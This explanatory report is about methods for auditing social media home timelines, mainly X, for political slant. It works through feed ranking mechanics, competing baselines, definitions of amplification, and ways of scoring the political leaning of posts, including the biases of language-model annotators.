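# Auditing social media home timelines for political slant: methods, confounds and what audits can establish

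## The home timeline and the points where political slant can enter

A home timeline, or news feed, is the stream of posts that a social media platform shows users when they open its site or app. A user timeline is the list of posts that a single account has published or reposted. A user's friends are the accounts that the user follows, whether or not they follow back, although on Facebook friends are always mutual contacts.

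The simplest home timeline is a chronological feed, which shows only friends' posts, newest first. Twitter, which its new owner Elon Musk renamed X in 2023, had one until 2016, when it introduced ranking. In a ranked feed, the platform's software chooses the posts and their order, and on many platforms it also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. X opens on a ranked feed, "For You". Users have to switch manually to "Following", which shows only posts from accounts they follow, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a January 2026 commentary from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

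Slant is a difference in political leaning between the home timeline and a stated baseline, such as everything the user's friends posted that day. To measure it, auditors give each post, link or account a leaning score, which in this report runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and compare the timeline's average with the baseline's. Slant can be deliberate, as when a programmer writes a rule against one party, but software with no representation of parties can also produce it.

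### One post on its way to two feeds

Suppose a state legislator posts an angry, somewhat right-of-centre attack on a rent-control bill. Ann follows the legislator, but Ben does not.

Whether either of them sees the post depends first on whom they follow. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, and that alone can tilt a feed. The platform also influences whom they follow, because it suggests accounts and ranks search results. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that accounts favoured by these systems end up over-represented in follow lists, as do accounts that gained followers because they ranked well in the past. Ann may follow the legislator only because the platform recommended him two years ago, and an auditor who compares her feed with posts from the accounts she follows will attribute the effect of that recommendation to her own taste.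 Suggestions do not always make follow lists more one-sided, though. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature that used test accounts, which researchers create and run. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks than the accounts that took them.

Posts from followed accounts can also introduce slant. A chronological feed shows each post once, so accounts that post more take up more of the feed. If Ann follows 50 accounts on the left that post once a day and 50 on the right that post three times a day, three quarters of her chronological feed comes from the right, although her follow list is evenly split. The newest posts appear at the top, so what she sees first also depends on when she opens the app.

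A ranked feed adds a retrieval step. Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take too much computation, so a process that needs less computation first collects candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates per visit in the code that X released in 2025. In the documentation for its May 2026 code, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates. The first is a store of recent posts, which supplies posts by accounts the user follows (in-network posts). The second is a search of the whole platform for posts by accounts the user does not follow (out-of-network posts). For that search, one model turns the user's characteristics and past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system then retrieves the posts whose lists most closely match the user's list.

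The legislator's post becomes a candidate for Ann because she follows him, but for Ben only if his past activity resembles that of people who respond to such posts. Ben may be a tenant who has spent a month arguing with landlords in the replies, and a search based on engagement could well bring him more posts from landlords. If one side publishes more, or publishes more that people react to, there is also more from that side for the search to find. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election and found, as Efstratiou and colleagues report, that right-leaning accounts benefited most from out-of-network exposure.

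The system then scores the candidates. A model predicts, for this viewer and this post, the probability of each of a list of actions: a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report and so on. The score is a weighted sum,

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action),

with positive weights for actions such as likes and negative ones for actions such as reports. In August 2026 X published the weights in use, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so one report does not cancel 468 likes.

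Suppose the model gives Ann a 4% chance of liking the legislator's post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The post's score from these three actions is 0.020 + 0.050 − 0.023, or about 0.047. Suppose also that a calm post in favour of the bill, from a housing charity that both Ann and Ben follow, has a 6% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report. It scores 0.030 + 0.010 − 0.002, or about 0.038. Ann sees the attack above the defence, although she is more likely to like the defence. According to JOPR, the code multiplies the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75. If the probabilities are the same for Ben, the legislator's post, which is out-of-network for him, scores 0.035 and appears below the charity's.

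This arithmetic has no term for party. If right-leaning posts draw more replies per reader than left-leaning ones, the feed will show more of them, and the same would happen for left-leaning posts if they drew more replies. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, argues in the Leibniz-HBI commentary that X acquires a rightward slant this way because the model has learned that anger holds attention, so nobody needs to write a political preference into the code. This is an expert's opinion without a measurement behind it, but it fits what Efstratiou and colleagues found in Twitter feeds from February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than others did, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Musk.

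People still choose the weights and can add multipliers, and a multiplier with a commercial purpose can have a political effect. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. If supporters of one party bought more checkmarks, that party gained reach. In the 2025 code, these boosts were either gone or in parts that no longer ran. An explicit political label may not affect the order of posts. The 2025 code could label each post as, for example, left, right or neutral, but only to count how many of each kind the system served. In the released code, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used the label.

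A rule meant to keep the feed varied can also shift its political balance. By JOPR's reading, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. For the follow list with 50 quiet accounts on the left and 50 busy ones on the right, the penalty falls entirely on the right, and an auditor who used the chronological feed as the baseline would probably record a leftward slant.

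Some filters run before scoring and remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. Others run afterwards and remove spam, violence and gore. Again by JOPR's reading, the August 2026 code applied 26 more checks to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, so a spam classifier could hide the legislator's post from Ben and leave it in Ann's feed. Slant enters here if the classifier makes more mistakes on one side's vocabulary, or if it makes no mistakes but one side breaks the rules more often.

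Sometimes the filter is openly about politics. Brazil's electoral court set a rule for the country's 2026 election that led X to alter its feed there, and an official at the US State Department described the alteration as censorship, according to Morales's *X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship* (2026). The rule bars platforms from showing a candidate's posts to people who do not follow that candidate, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026) reports that the aim was to reduce unequal treatment of candidates by the companies' algorithms. The rule favours no party by name, but it must help candidates who already have large followings against those who depend on recommendations. If the candidates with large followings are mostly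 on one side, the rule changes the political mix of out-of-network posts.

Curation can also change the political share of a feed while leaving the number of political posts almost the same. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines several changes to Facebook's ranking, including one in 2018 that favoured personal and conversational posts over those of publishers. The volume of political posts barely changed, but a large quantity of little-noticed, non-political material from Pages (the accounts of businesses, media and organisations) dropped out, so political posts made up a larger share of what was left. An auditor who looks only at shares could mistake this for a decision to promote politics.

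### Leaning feeds and slanted feeds

A feed's slant does not show how much ranking contributed, since ranking may add nothing to a heavily one-sided feed or add slant to one that looks almost balanced. In a hypothetical example, three users have friends who each published 100 political posts in a day, with every left-leaning post scored −0.5 and every right-leaning post +0.5. The ranked feed shows each user 20 political posts, all from friends.

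| User | Friends' posts (left / right) | Average leaning | Ranked feed (left / right) | Average leaning | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 80 | +0.30 | 4 / 16 | +0.30 | 0 |
| B | 50 / 50 | 0 | 7 / 13 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| C | 20 / 80 | +0.30 | 8 / 12 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

User A has by far the most right-leaning feed, but ranking did not contribute to that lean. User B's feed leans half as far to the right, and ranking produced all of the lean. User C would correctly tell a pollster that the feed is mostly right-wing, even though ranking moved it to the left. A screenshot of any of these feeds would capture only the information in the table's fifth column.

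The Twitter data from February 2023 contain something close to User A. They include the ranked and chronological feeds of the same 806 US residents, recorded at the same time. Efstratiou and colleagues took 376 of them, half from each political side, and linked any two who saw the same account. They then measured how strongly the links stayed within political camps, on a scale where 0 means the links are unrelated to politics and 1 means every link joins people on the same side. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06. Sorting by party was weak in both, but stronger in the chronological feeds.

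Slant like User B's has also appeared in comparisons of real feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. "For You" raised left-leaning users' exposure to right-leaning content by more than 22% and cut right-leaning users' exposure to left-leaning content by 17%. Both changes are shifts to the right, but they make left-leaning users' feeds more mixed and right-leaning users' feeds less mixed. The percentages are relative, so if a tenth of someone's "Following" feed leans right, a 22% rise brings that share to about an eighth.

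### Why the question is contested

People on both political sides believe that platforms work against them. According to the Leibniz-HBI commentary, many Republican and conservative users felt that Twitter was restricting their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it. Since Musk took over, critics have accused him of enlarging his own audience and that of accounts close to his views. In the February 2023 data, Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 matched participants through their chronological feeds and 179 through their ranked ones. Ranking therefore spread his posts more widely, but the data do not show whether anyone ordered it to.

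The US government has taken up the conservative complaint. On 20 February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection and antitrust agency, announced an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms (Lenhart and Broniatowski, 2025, *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*). The FTC (2025) asked how companies "deny or degrade" access to their services because of what users say or whom they associate with, and it invited people who thought platforms had banned or "shadow banned" them to comment by 21 May. It received more than 3,000 comments. By the end of August 2026, the agency was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube, according to unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026). The agency had not accused the company of wrongdoing, and no suit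 appears to have followed by early December 2026.

The YouTube investigation concerns whether the company misled users by breaking its own published policies when it banned accounts or demoted content. Whether a platform follows its policies does not determine whether its feed favours one party. A timeline audit can also detect almost nothing about bans, because a banned account's posts are missing from both the ranked feed and the baseline. Conservatives may have lost accounts to moderation while the remaining conservative posts gained from ranking, so claims of bias against them and in their favour could both be true of different stages. A timeline audit tests only whether curation changes the political mix of the posts that remain.

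## Choosing what to compare the timeline with

Suppose a user's friends publish 100 political posts in a day, 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning. The user opens the app in the evening and reads 50 posts. A chronological feed would show the newest 50, of which 33 lean left and 17 lean right. The ranked feed shows 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning posts from friends, plus 2 left-leaning and 8 right-leaning posts from strangers, so 28 of its 50 posts, or 56%, lean right.

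The size of the slant depends on the baseline. The last two columns give the slant in percentage points, with a plus sign for a slant to the right.

| Baseline | Right-leaning share of the baseline | Whole ranked feed (56% right) | Friends' posts in the ranked feed (50% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 34% | +22 | +16 |
| Everything friends posted | 40% | +16 | +10 |
| Even split | 50% | +6 | 0 |

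A claim that the feed is slanted has no meaning until the speaker names a baseline. By choosing different baselines, a critic of the platform could report a slant of 22 points and a defender could report none, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

The 22-point difference has three parts. Keeping only the newest 50 posts lowers the right-leaning share from 40% to 34%, which accounts for 6 points. The ranking system's choice among friends' posts raises the share from 40% to 50%, which accounts for 10, and strangers' posts raise it to 56%, which accounts for the other 6. An auditor who attributed all 22 points to ranking would wrongly include the 6 that come from the cut-off in the chronological feed.

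### Everything friends posted

Comparing the timeline with everything posted by the accounts a user follows removes the user's choice of accounts from the measured slant. If the auditor also excludes strangers' posts from the timeline, the slant reflects only how the system selects among posts from followed accounts. Otherwise, it also reflects how the platform finds strangers' posts to show.

The auditor has to decide how far back the baseline goes. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) simulated a Twitter-like platform for 6,363 French accounts, using posts from March 2023, and included posts from the 18 hours before each visit in the baseline. They wanted a large enough pool without too much computation. The window was also close to what volunteers' browsers had recorded on the real site, where the oldest post in a session was 16.4 hours old on average. A much shorter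 window would leave out posts that the ranking system could have chosen, and a much longer one would fill the baseline with stale posts.

A pool of posts also gives more weight to friends who post often. An auditor can instead count each followed account once, although averaging over friends can also mislead. Efstratiou and colleagues did this with the Twitter feeds from February 2023. About 7% of the accounts that Democrats followed leaned right, compared with about 14% of the accounts in their ranked feeds. For Republicans, the share rose from about 50% to about 57%. The relative gains, 105% and 13%, differ greatly, but both are increases of 6 or 7 percentage points. Right-leaning accounts also gained against the chronological feed, so the direction of this result is the same with either baseline.

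### The chronological feed and its own tilt

The chronological feed shows what the user would see after switching ranking off. The difference between it and the ranked timeline combines the effects of the system's choice among friends' posts, its addition of strangers' posts, and time order itself.

A chronological feed shows more posts from accounts that post often, as Ann's follow list showed earlier. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the February 2023 feeds that Efstratiou's team later reanalysed. For each participant, they took the first ten posts of the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from followed accounts. The New York Times appeared 529 times in the chronological feeds and 135 times in the ranked ones, and the accounts that lost most under ranking were news outlets. The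 researchers attribute this to outlets posting more often than ordinary accounts. If the outlets a user follows lean mostly one way, showing fewer of their posts will register as slant, as with the penalty on repeat authors described earlier.

A chronological baseline can also have a more directly political tilt. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment on Twitter in which news made up 3.26% of posts under time order and 0.94% under ranking. The news in the chronological feeds was also closer to the participants' own politics. Compared with such a baseline, ranking moves left-leaning users' feeds to the right and right-leaning users' feeds to the left. In a sample with many more left-leaning users, the average would show a rightward slant.

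The time of day matters because a chronological feed covers such a short period. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, for accounts with realistic numbers of friends, the median post was 47 minutes old in the chronological feed and four and a half hours old in the ranked feed. In the example above, the newest 50 posts held 33 from the left and 17 from the right, so the older 50 held 27 and 23. Had the user opened the app when those older posts were the newest, the chronological feed would have been 46% right-leaning, and the same ranked feed would have shown a slant of 10 points instead of 22. Recording feeds at nine every morning builds that hour's posting habits into the baseline, so an auditor can record at random times to spread the error out.

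Reposts can cause a smaller error. In the February 2023 data, participants did not follow about 39% of the accounts in their chronological feeds, because a friend's repost appears under the original author's name. An auditor who identifies friends' posts by author would wrongly exclude these reposts from the baseline.

Auditors still use time order despite these faults, and they have decent reasons. It is simple enough for anyone to check, users remember it as the way feeds once worked, and X users can still select it, so auditors can observe it directly instead of modelling it. Milli and colleagues give this last reason for their choice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concede that time order is not neutral but use it because earlier audits did and they had no better null model. The case for time order is weaker on other platforms. On Facebook, someone has to decide whether a chronological feed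 includes posts from groups and posts that friends commented on, and on YouTube, a list of every new video would be useless.

Whether the baseline's tilt is a defect depends on the question. To measure how switching ranking off would change a user's feed, an auditor needs to keep the tilt in the baseline, because the unranked feed would have it too. The full pool of friends' posts, if the auditor can collect it, is a better comparison for the narrower question of whether ranking favours one side among those posts.

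### Holdback groups, even splits and stated preferences

A platform, unlike outside auditors, can randomly keep some of its users off ranking altogether. Twitter did so when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares the ranked users with this holdback group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more from ranking than the mainstream left. People in a holdback group have used a different feed for years and may have come to follow and like different things. The comparison includes these slow effects, which are missed by comparing two feeds recorded from one account at the same moment, because those feeds share a follow list and a history. Chronological order has its own tilt, which still affects the comparison because the holdback group reads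 a chronological feed. Ranking also affects the group indirectly, since its members see posts that their friends found in ranked feeds and reposted.

An even left-right split is easy to use as a comparison because it needs no second feed. However, it can't isolate the effect of ranking. A one-sided feed may get its whole lean from the follow list, as User A's did. Ranking can also produce an even split, as in the example above, where the friends' posts are balanced only because ranking moved them 10 points to the right. An even split is a standard of fairness, like the one some people apply to broadcasters, and it suits questions about what people see, whatever the cause. It also requires a defensible midpoint and a rule for neutral posts.

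The last candidate is a feed built from what users say they want. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each of about twenty posts, whether they wanted to see posts like it, and scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The ten posts with the highest scores formed a hypothetical feed. Comparing the ranked feed with this hypothetical one separates what people react to from what they endorse on reflection. The two differed in politics. Participants rated the political posts in their ranked feeds 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in their chronological feeds, although they rated ranked posts slightly higher overall.

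The hypothetical feed was less partisan than the ranked one, almost entirely because it held fewer posts from the other side. A platform that showed each user a mix of both parties would therefore look slanted towards that user's opposing side when compared with this baseline. The pool also held only twenty posts, about half of them picked by the ranking system under audit. That is too few to show whether users would welcome civil posts from their opponents if they were offered some.

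### The argument over "amplification"

Public debate usually describes the effect of ranking as "amplification", which, like "slanted", leaves the basis for comparison unspecified. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) identifies three meanings in use and argues that the word is too ambiguous for law, particularly law that touches on speech.

One definition of amplification is that a post reaches more people than it would have under a different design. A judge applying this definition would have to choose the other design, decide whether seeing a headline counts as exposure, and set a threshold such as 10% more viewers. A second definition counts showing a post at all as amplifying it. Space in a feed is limited, so every post shown displaces others, and a ban on amplifying some kind of content would amount to a ban on distributing it. A third definition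 covers posts that users did not ask for or whose appearance they cannot explain, but people use recommendation systems so that they do not have to ask for each item.

Applied to the 50-post feed at the start of this section, the first reading gives a different answer for each row of the table, the second covers all 28 right-leaning posts, and the third covers perhaps only the 8 from strangers. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, concluded in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021) that many models for regulating amplification face serious constitutional hurdles in the United States, so the vagueness is not the only legal obstacle. Stray and colleagues recommend plainer wording, such as saying that a post had a stated percentage more reach in one system than it would have had in another.

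In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in how widely content spreads when one algorithm replaces another, "holding user behavior constant". A measurement has to define the content and the baseline, and to count impressions (how often people saw the content) rather than likes or shares, which depend more on users. Those requirements are fairly easy to meet. A measurement also has to separate the algorithm's effect from people's behaviour, and to state the period it covers, because people adapt. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt. Publishers adapt too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani name no correct baseline and doubt that one exists. They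 would prefer comparisons among several algorithms.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich object to treating the ranking model as "the algorithm". Moderation and hand-written business rules also affect what people see, and every part of the system influences whom they follow. Comparing the timeline with a chronological baseline therefore leaves out the advantage the platform has already given some accounts by helping them gain followers.

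Lum and Lazovich use a simulation of 100 accounts to show how past ranking can distort a comparison with time order. In each round, every account posts a random number that represents its current interest, and the system shows each user the posts closest to the user's own number. A few accounts receive an unjustified bonus that moves their posts up. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' impressions under ranking by their impressions under time order. If the earlier rounds were unbiased, a large bonus produces a ratio of about four. If the bonus was present from the start, the ratio is about one whatever the size of the bonus, because the follow lists already reflect the bias. If the system used to give a large bonus and now gives a small one, the ratio falls below one, so the platform appears to be demoting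 accounts that it still favours.

The simulated users follow accounts without regard to interest, so bias passes into their follow lists more easily than it would if they chose whom to follow as people do. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that they simplified, and the ratio of four is not an estimate for a real platform. But the mechanism is easy to find in real audits. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the test accounts chose the first accounts they followed from X's page of suggestions, so X influenced the baseline before the first measurement. During the experiment, they could also follow authors they saw in the "For You" feed.

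In November 2024, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the "Following" feed on X and about 18.4% of "For You", a relative rise of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% and about 6.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among posts with a political lean, the right's share was about 70% in "Following" and 75% in "For You", so comparing the feeds gives a slant of about 5 points. But "Following", the baseline, is already about 20 points to the right of an even split, and the comparison cannot show how much of that came from X's suggestions, from the personas that the researchers gave the accounts, or from how much each side posted in the weeks after a presidential election. The researchers also caution that "For You" draws on a wider pool of posts, so the 5 points are not an effect of ranking alone.

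Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the neutral baseline. For plainly harmful content, a platform could count how many people saw it. For unfairness between groups, it could measure how unequally exposure is distributed and check separately that readers are satisfied. The first method works well for content such as incitement to violence. The second does not settle a dispute about political slant, because anyone who says that one party gets too much exposure must have a fair share in mind. Whether that share is half, the party's share of the vote or one based on the size of its willing audience, it is itself a baseline.

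The definition by Stray and colleagues is the easier of the two for an outside auditor to use, because it describes a change that a platform could make and that someone could measure. Lum and Lazovich's argument limits what the auditor can conclude. If a platform favoured the same side in the past, a slant measured against the chronological feed understates that side's total advantage, and a slant of zero does not show that the platform has been neutral. Auditors can partly address this by publishing the political mix of both feeds along with the difference between them, so that readers who prefer another baseline can recalculate the slant.

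### Writing down the audit question

An auditor should be able to fill in this sentence before collecting any data:

> For [accounts], did [posts, with the rule for scoring them] make up a larger share of the first [number] posts in the ranked feed than of [baseline], between [first date] and [last date]?

The choice of user accounts can reverse an audit's result. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, ranking showed posts by far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than time order did, averaged over all users. But far-left users saw 42% more posts from communist members. The researchers conclude that ranking mostly favoured content that matched each user's views. The entry for posts must cover whether strangers' posts count, which changed the result by 6 points in the worked example, and how to treat reposts.

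Feed depth matters because two selections from the same pool grow more alike as they get longer. In the worked example, ranking and time order would give the same 100 friends' posts at a depth of 100, so the slant between them would be zero. Depth also affects measures other than slant. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at only the first ten posts, ranking reduced the effective number of different friends in the feed by 40%, compared with 30% at realistic session lengths. The median session their volunteers recorded was 30 posts long, which is a sensible default depth.

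An audit needs to report when its baseline was collected, because platforms change how a feed works without changing its name. In November 2024, X's "Following" tab was chronological. X has since begun sorting it by predicted engagement using its Grok AI, Social Media Today reported. Users can switch back to chronological order through a menu, according to NDTV, but an auditor who records the tab without switching will be comparing one ranked feed with another.

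## Scoring the political leaning of posts

An auditor has to score the political leaning of the posts in both the timeline and the baseline, and the scoring method can change the result as much as the baseline can. Suppose a state legislator's angry post about rent control has no hashtag and no link. Methods that score hashtags or links skip it. A method that scores authors might put it at +1, because the legislator mostly reposts right-wing accounts. A language model that reads the text might put it at +0.3.

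### Hashtags

Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, ran politically neutral automated accounts on Twitter and scored the posts shown to them in two ways, one of which used hashtags. For the hashtag method, they treated the hashtags in each tweet about the 2018 US midterm elections as a sentence. They then ran word2vec on these sentences, which turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. After dropping hashtags that appeared fewer than five times, they had 54,533 left.

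They then drew a line through the vectors for #voteblue and #votered and projected every other hashtag onto it. If *b* and *r* are the vectors of the two poles and *h* is the vector of another hashtag, its place on the line is

position = (h − b) · (r − b) / |r − b|²,

which is 0 at #voteblue and 1 at #votered. Rescaling the positions gives scores from −1 to +1. A tweet's score is the average of its hashtags' scores, and a feed's score is the average of its tweets' scores.

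The method needs almost no human judgement beyond the choice of poles, but it ignores every post without a hashtag. Because it scores hashtags by what they appear alongside rather than by the opinions expressed, people who use an opponent's slogan to mock it shift that slogan's score towards their own side. A hashtag that both sides fight over can score near the middle, as can hashtags unrelated to politics. Vectors from 2018 also don't cover later slogans, so an auditor has to retrain them on recent posts.

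### Websites

A link can take the score of the website it leads to. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, derived such scores from the habits of registered voters. They matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records by name and location, and counted who linked to each website between May 2011 and April 2022. The score is

score = (R − D) / (R + D),

where R is the proportion of the panel's Republicans who ever shared a link to the site and D is the same proportion for Democrats. CNN's site scores −0.132, which means that a Republican was about 77% as likely as a Democrat to have shared it.

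Using proportions corrects for the number of people in each party, but not for how many different sites they link to. Democrats in the panel shared links to 74.9 different sites on average and Republicans to 54.5. A site whose shares came from the two parties in that ratio would score about −0.16, so by that standard CNN is slightly right of the middle.

Audience-based scores from different teams agree closely. Yang and colleagues report that their scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores from Facebook sharing, but only 0.74 with ratings from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias, and 0.49 with ratings from paid online workers. Who shares a site is evidently related to what it publishes, but someone who links to an article to attack it counts the same as someone who agrees with it.

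Coverage has improved since Chen's team used the older voter-based scores, which covered only 21.7% of the news sites in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). The newer set covers more than 129,000 sites of all kinds, but every article on a site still gets the same score. That may matter little for articles as published, since *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites a check in which the labels of individual articles differed from their outlet's in only 3.11% of cases. But users choose which articles to share, and a conservative who links to a liberal newspaper may well pick a column that criticises liberals.

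### Outlet ratings that disagree

Auditors can also take an outlet's score from an outside organization, though its ratings may not always include a number. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Media Bias Fact Check to audit Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Media Bias Fact Check had rated 449 of the websites in the audited feeds but given numerical scores to only 180. For the other 60%, the researchers filled in the average score for sites with the same bias and reliability categories.

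Findings can also depend on which organisation's ratings are used. For their holdback-group comparison, Twitter's own researchers scored links to political news from April to August 2020 using ratings from AllSides and, separately, from Ad Fontes Media, a similar organisation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reports that, under the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had distinctly low amplification, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little, although neutral outlets were amplified significantly less than the rest.

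AllSides and Ad Fontes largely agree about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tends to put outlets on the left closer to the centre. Moving an outlet from one category to another changes the averages of both, even though users saw the same posts. Under AllSides, the left category gained 12% overall, Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed lost 2%. Moving Vox towards the centre while leaving BuzzFeed in place would make the left look less favoured. Some of the discrepancy may also come from outlets that only one body rated, since the AllSides ratings covered about 101 million tweets and the Ad Fontes ratings about 89 million. The researchers published both results without endorsing either set of ratings, which is sensible when no rating is authoritative.

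### When ranking removes the links

A table in the midterm audit shows a further problem with any score that uses only links. Duskin and colleagues counted links to websites that frequently fail fact-checks, and grouped their automated accounts by the political leaning of the accounts they followed. The table's percentages are averages across accounts, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the raw counts.

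| Followed accounts | Feed | Low-quality links | All links | Posts | Low-quality share of links | Low-quality share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Ranked | 14 | 157 | 13,120 | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Left-leaning | Chronological | 89 | 2,412 | 12,491 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Neutral | Ranked | 250 | 1,237 | 20,263 | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 496 | 4,708 | 19,812 | 11.0% | 2.5% |
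| Right-leaning | Ranked | 84 | 270 | 12,575 | 29.3% | 0.7% |
| Right-leaning | Chronological | 708 | 2,394 | 12,283 | 31.5% | 5.8% |

For the accounts with left-leaning networks, ranking cut low-quality links from 0.7% to 0.1% of posts but raised them from 3.8% to 9.0% of links. Ranking removed most links of every kind, reducing them from about 19% of posts to about 1%, and it removed a larger share of the good ones than of the bad ones. Someone scrolling through the ranked feed therefore saw fewer bad links, but each link they saw was more likely to be bad. People could cite this table to claim either that ranking "promotes" unreliable sites or that it "suppresses" them.

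For these accounts, a slant score based only on links would compare about 1% of the ranked feed with about 19% of the chronological feed. The five accounts made 48 visits each, so the ranked feed supplied about two links for every three visits and the chronological feed about ten per visit. Many visits would have no score for the ranked feed, and on others a single link to a partisan site would determine the score. The links that remain after ranking are also not a random sample. If ranking drops newspapers' own posts and keeps the links that commentators attach to arguments, the average leaning of the links will shift, whatever happens to the other 99% of the feed. An auditor who scores links should report the proportion of posts with a scorable link in each feed and describe the result as a slant in links.

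### Authors

Posts without links or hashtags can still be scored by their author. Duskin and colleagues first sorted the accounts that were influential in the election discussion into a left and a right camp, according to who engaged with them. Other accounts got −1 if more than 80% of their retweets of these influential accounts went to the left camp, and +1 if more than 80% went to the right. Accounts that retweeted both camps equally or retweeted neither got 0, so a bird-watching club would get the same score as a journalist who retweets both camps equally.

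Efstratiou and colleagues instead scored each account by the proportion of its followers, among the 376 matched participants, who leaned right. Because a proportion from two or three followers is unreliable, they labelled an account left or right only if an 80% confidence interval for the proportion lay entirely below or above one half. By this rule, two followers from the same side are enough for a label, but a 7–3 split among ten followers is not. Only about 10% of accounts received a label, and the rest counted as neutral. The main results were much the same under stricter and looser rules.

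Both methods give every post its author's leaning, so the legislator's holiday photographs and moderate posts all score +1. Scores based on followers can also mislead because some people follow politicians they dislike.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can use a post's text to distinguish an attack on a party from praise for it. The auditor gives the model the text and a question, then checks a sample of its labels against labels from people. Efstratiou and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label whether posts were political and whether they were agitating. They checked the political labels against about 30,600 posts that the original participants had labelled. Agreement was higher for posts that more people had labelled, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably one person's unusual judgement. For agitation, one researcher labelled 200 posts without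 seeing the model's answers. Against these labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.7 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The model received only text, so its labels did not account for pictures or video.

Important findings now depend on such labels. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found in a 2023 experiment that X's ranking promoted conservative content. According to an online summary of the paper, the researchers labelled posts with Meta's Llama 3 and validated the labels against human annotators.

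In recent tests of even-handedness, the direction of language models' errors has varied. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the errors four models made when labelling ideology. On elections, all four erred to the right. On race and racism, all but GPT erred to the left, and errors on abortion had no significant direction. A ranked feed with more election news than its baseline could therefore be scored as further right solely because of its topics.

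Models can also rely on cues instead of arguments. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models and people linked feelings about partisan topics to ideology in the same direction, but models without extra training on human labels exaggerated the link. Party names are another cue. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration, both without a party name and with each of four party names. Attributing a statement to the far-right Freedom Party made the models 17 percentage points more likely to call it negative. Attributing it to the Greens made them about 46 points more likely to call it positive, compared with 22 points for human coders under the same statistical specification. A more conservative specification put the models' figure at 14 points. To test for this effect, an auditor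 can label a sample of posts with and without the author's name and count how many labels change.

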